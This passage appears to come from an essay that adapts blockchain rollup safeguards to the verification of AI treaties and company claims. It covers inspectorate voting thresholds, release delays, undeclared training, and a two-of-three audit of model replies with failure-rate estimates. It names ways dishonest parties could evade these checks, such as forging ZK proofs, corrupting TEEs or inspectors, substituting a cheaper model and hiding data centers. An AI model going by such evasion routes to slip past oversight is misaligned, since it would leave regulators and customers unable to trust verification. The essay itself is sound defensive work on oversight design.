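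Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers for checking an international agreement: security features in AI chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These differ much more than two zkVMs do. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. If a hidden data center defeated all three technical layers, the chance of all six missing it would rise to 12.5%.

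### An inspectorate of rivals

Members of a rollup's security council may be dishonest, but they usually all want the rollup to survive. An inspectorate for an AI treaty would include rivals, and some members would want a false verdict.

Suppose a council has 12 members, four from each of two rival states and four from neutral ones. If establishing a violation takes nine votes, the eight members from outside the accused state can't do it unless someone from that state joins them. If it takes eight votes, all eight must agree. If each independently has a 90% chance of being convinced by good evidence, they will all agree 43% of the time. Requiring only seven votes raises the chance of establishing a real violation to 81%, but then one rival needs only three neutral members to convict the other falsely.

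As with rollup councils, the number of votes required should depend on the power being used. Three members might be enough to demand that somebody recompute a result, since an unfounded demand wastes time but doesn't convict anyone. Penalties should need many more votes. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement. States may not use the powers they have, though. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever invoked the right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

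Repairs are also harder, because a state that finds a soundness bug in the agreed verifier may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. This is a good reason to pay outside researchers to report bugs and to let anyone inspect the verifier's code.

### Delays before a model's release

A challenge period works on a rollup because the money stays in the bridge until the period ends. But a customer may act on an AI model's reply immediately, and a company can copy a newly trained model in ways nobody can reliably reverse.

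A delay can still help before an irreversible step. For example, a rule might let a company release a model widely only after an evaluation shows that the model's risks are manageable. The company could publish its proof of the score, then wait a week while others examine the proof. Similarly, an auditor who checks training steps during the run can demand a stop before the run exceeds the limit.

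Someone who asks a model to approve a large payment could wait 92.5 seconds for a Sable proof of a single reply, but most people in a conversation wouldn't wait that long.

Upgrade delays might transfer better. A company could announce the cryptographic commitment to a new model 30 days before switching to it, which would give outside evaluators time to repeat their tests. The delay would also hold up urgent safety fixes, so the company would need an exception for them, with limits like those on a security council.

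### A public scale for AI checks

L2BEAT's stages would be the easiest safeguard to copy, because a grade can describe a system however immature it is. An equivalent scale might look like this:

| Stage | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company publishes a commitment and records, and outsiders can check some of them |
| 1 | Proofs or recomputation decide, but a named inspectorate can overrule them by a high vote |
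| 2 | Anyone can verify the result, and people step in only when two checks provably conflict |

Each of the three claims should get its own grade, since a company might have excellent proofs of its replies and no checks on its training. For replies, the grade should include whether a proof covers every token, the random choices and any hidden instructions the company adds to the prompt.

L2BEAT's rules on reproducible verifiers have a close equivalent in cryptographic checks of AI claims. Solberg says customers must never get the commitment, or the fingerprint of the model's other constants, from the server they are checking, because a dishonest server could supply values that match a substitute model. For an open model, anyone can recompute both.

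Grades would probably be low at first. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for a treaty aren't ready to deploy. If countries agreed now to pause training, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

### Training that nobody declares

An attacker can't take money from a rollup's bridge with a false state root unless she submits it. But a company or state that trains a model in secret can use the model without submitting any claim about it, and even three proof systems can't detect the training if they are given nothing to check.

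Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking the computation that a party declares from making sure that it has declared all of it. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) discusses a rule that chips may run only approved models and may not train new ones. Inspectors could check the declared replies with proofs or recomputation, but they would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

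*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks a GPU's declared work against the current it draws, using a reference, and examines what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt. Inspectors would have to protect the reference as carefully as the sensor, because anyone who could alter the reference might make hidden training look like declared work.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computation by purpose. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's chips, the error for a company with a million H100s would be 60,000 chips, more than three times the 16,384 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. A log of known chips also can't reveal a data center that nobody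 has found.

### A two-of-three check for one reply

The claim about replies suits the rollup approach best, because a customer who holds a reply can demand evidence for it. Suppose an outside evaluator has tested a secret model, and customers want to know that their replies come from the same one. The company serves a version with exact whole-number arithmetic and publishes the commitment that the evaluator tested. The audit then works as follows:

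1. The company signs a record of every prompt, random seed and reply, and gives it to the customer.
2. An auditor picks one record in 1,000, using random numbers that the company can't predict.
3. The company supplies a ZK proof that covers the whole reply and hides the weights.
4. A TEE in another firm's data center re-runs the request and signs the result.
5. An inspectorate re-runs it on a cluster that it guards, with software from a separate team.
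6. The reply passes if at least two of the three support it. A missing result counts as a failure, and inspectors investigate every disagreement, even when the reply passes.

The company must sign before the auditor chooses which replies to check, for the same reason that zkLLMPoT fixes the weights before revealing the test. FlashProve takes 72 times the normal GPU time, so proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the cost of running the model. If the company used a cheaper model for 1% of replies and the checks worked, 300 audits would have a 95% chance of catching it. Customers whose records the auditor might read would have to consent.

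To estimate the failure rate, suppose that in a given year a dishonest company has a 5% chance of being able to forge the ZK proof, a 5% chance of deceiving or corrupting the inspectorate's cluster, and a 30% chance of defeating the TEE. Add a 1% chance of a problem that defeats all three, such as a commitment to a different model from the one the evaluator tested. These figures are assumptions, and the first may be too low. *Lie to Me* (2026) found 13 bugs, seven of them affecting soundness, in four toolchains for writing ZK programs. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) reports that checks on intermediate values make up as much as 48.7% of the constraints in ZK programs for AI models. Developers are therefore tempted to remove some checks to save time, and removing a necessary one creates a soundness bug.

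Leaving the common problem aside, the chance that at least two of the checks fail is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 3.1%. Including it raises the total to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.031, or about 4.1%. A ZK proof alone would fail 6.0% of the time, so the vote by itself helps surprisingly little.

Investigating disagreements helps much more. If two checks fail and the third still works, the reply passes, but the third check's result differs from the other two. If inspectors then discover the truth 80% of the time, the total falls to about 1.7%, and more than half of that comes from the common problem.

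| Chance of defeating the TEE | Vote alone passes a false claim | With investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 10.7% | 3.1% |

If the company can defeat the TEE more than half the time, the vote alone is worse than relying on the ZK proof, so the TEE should be in a data center that the AI company doesn't control. Requiring both the ZK proof and the inspectorate's result would lower the risk to about 1.2% without any TEE, but every failed prover or broken cluster would then look like a violation. This is less of a problem for an auditor than for a rollup, which has to decide whether to pay out, because an auditor can usually take a few weeks to find out why two checks disagree.
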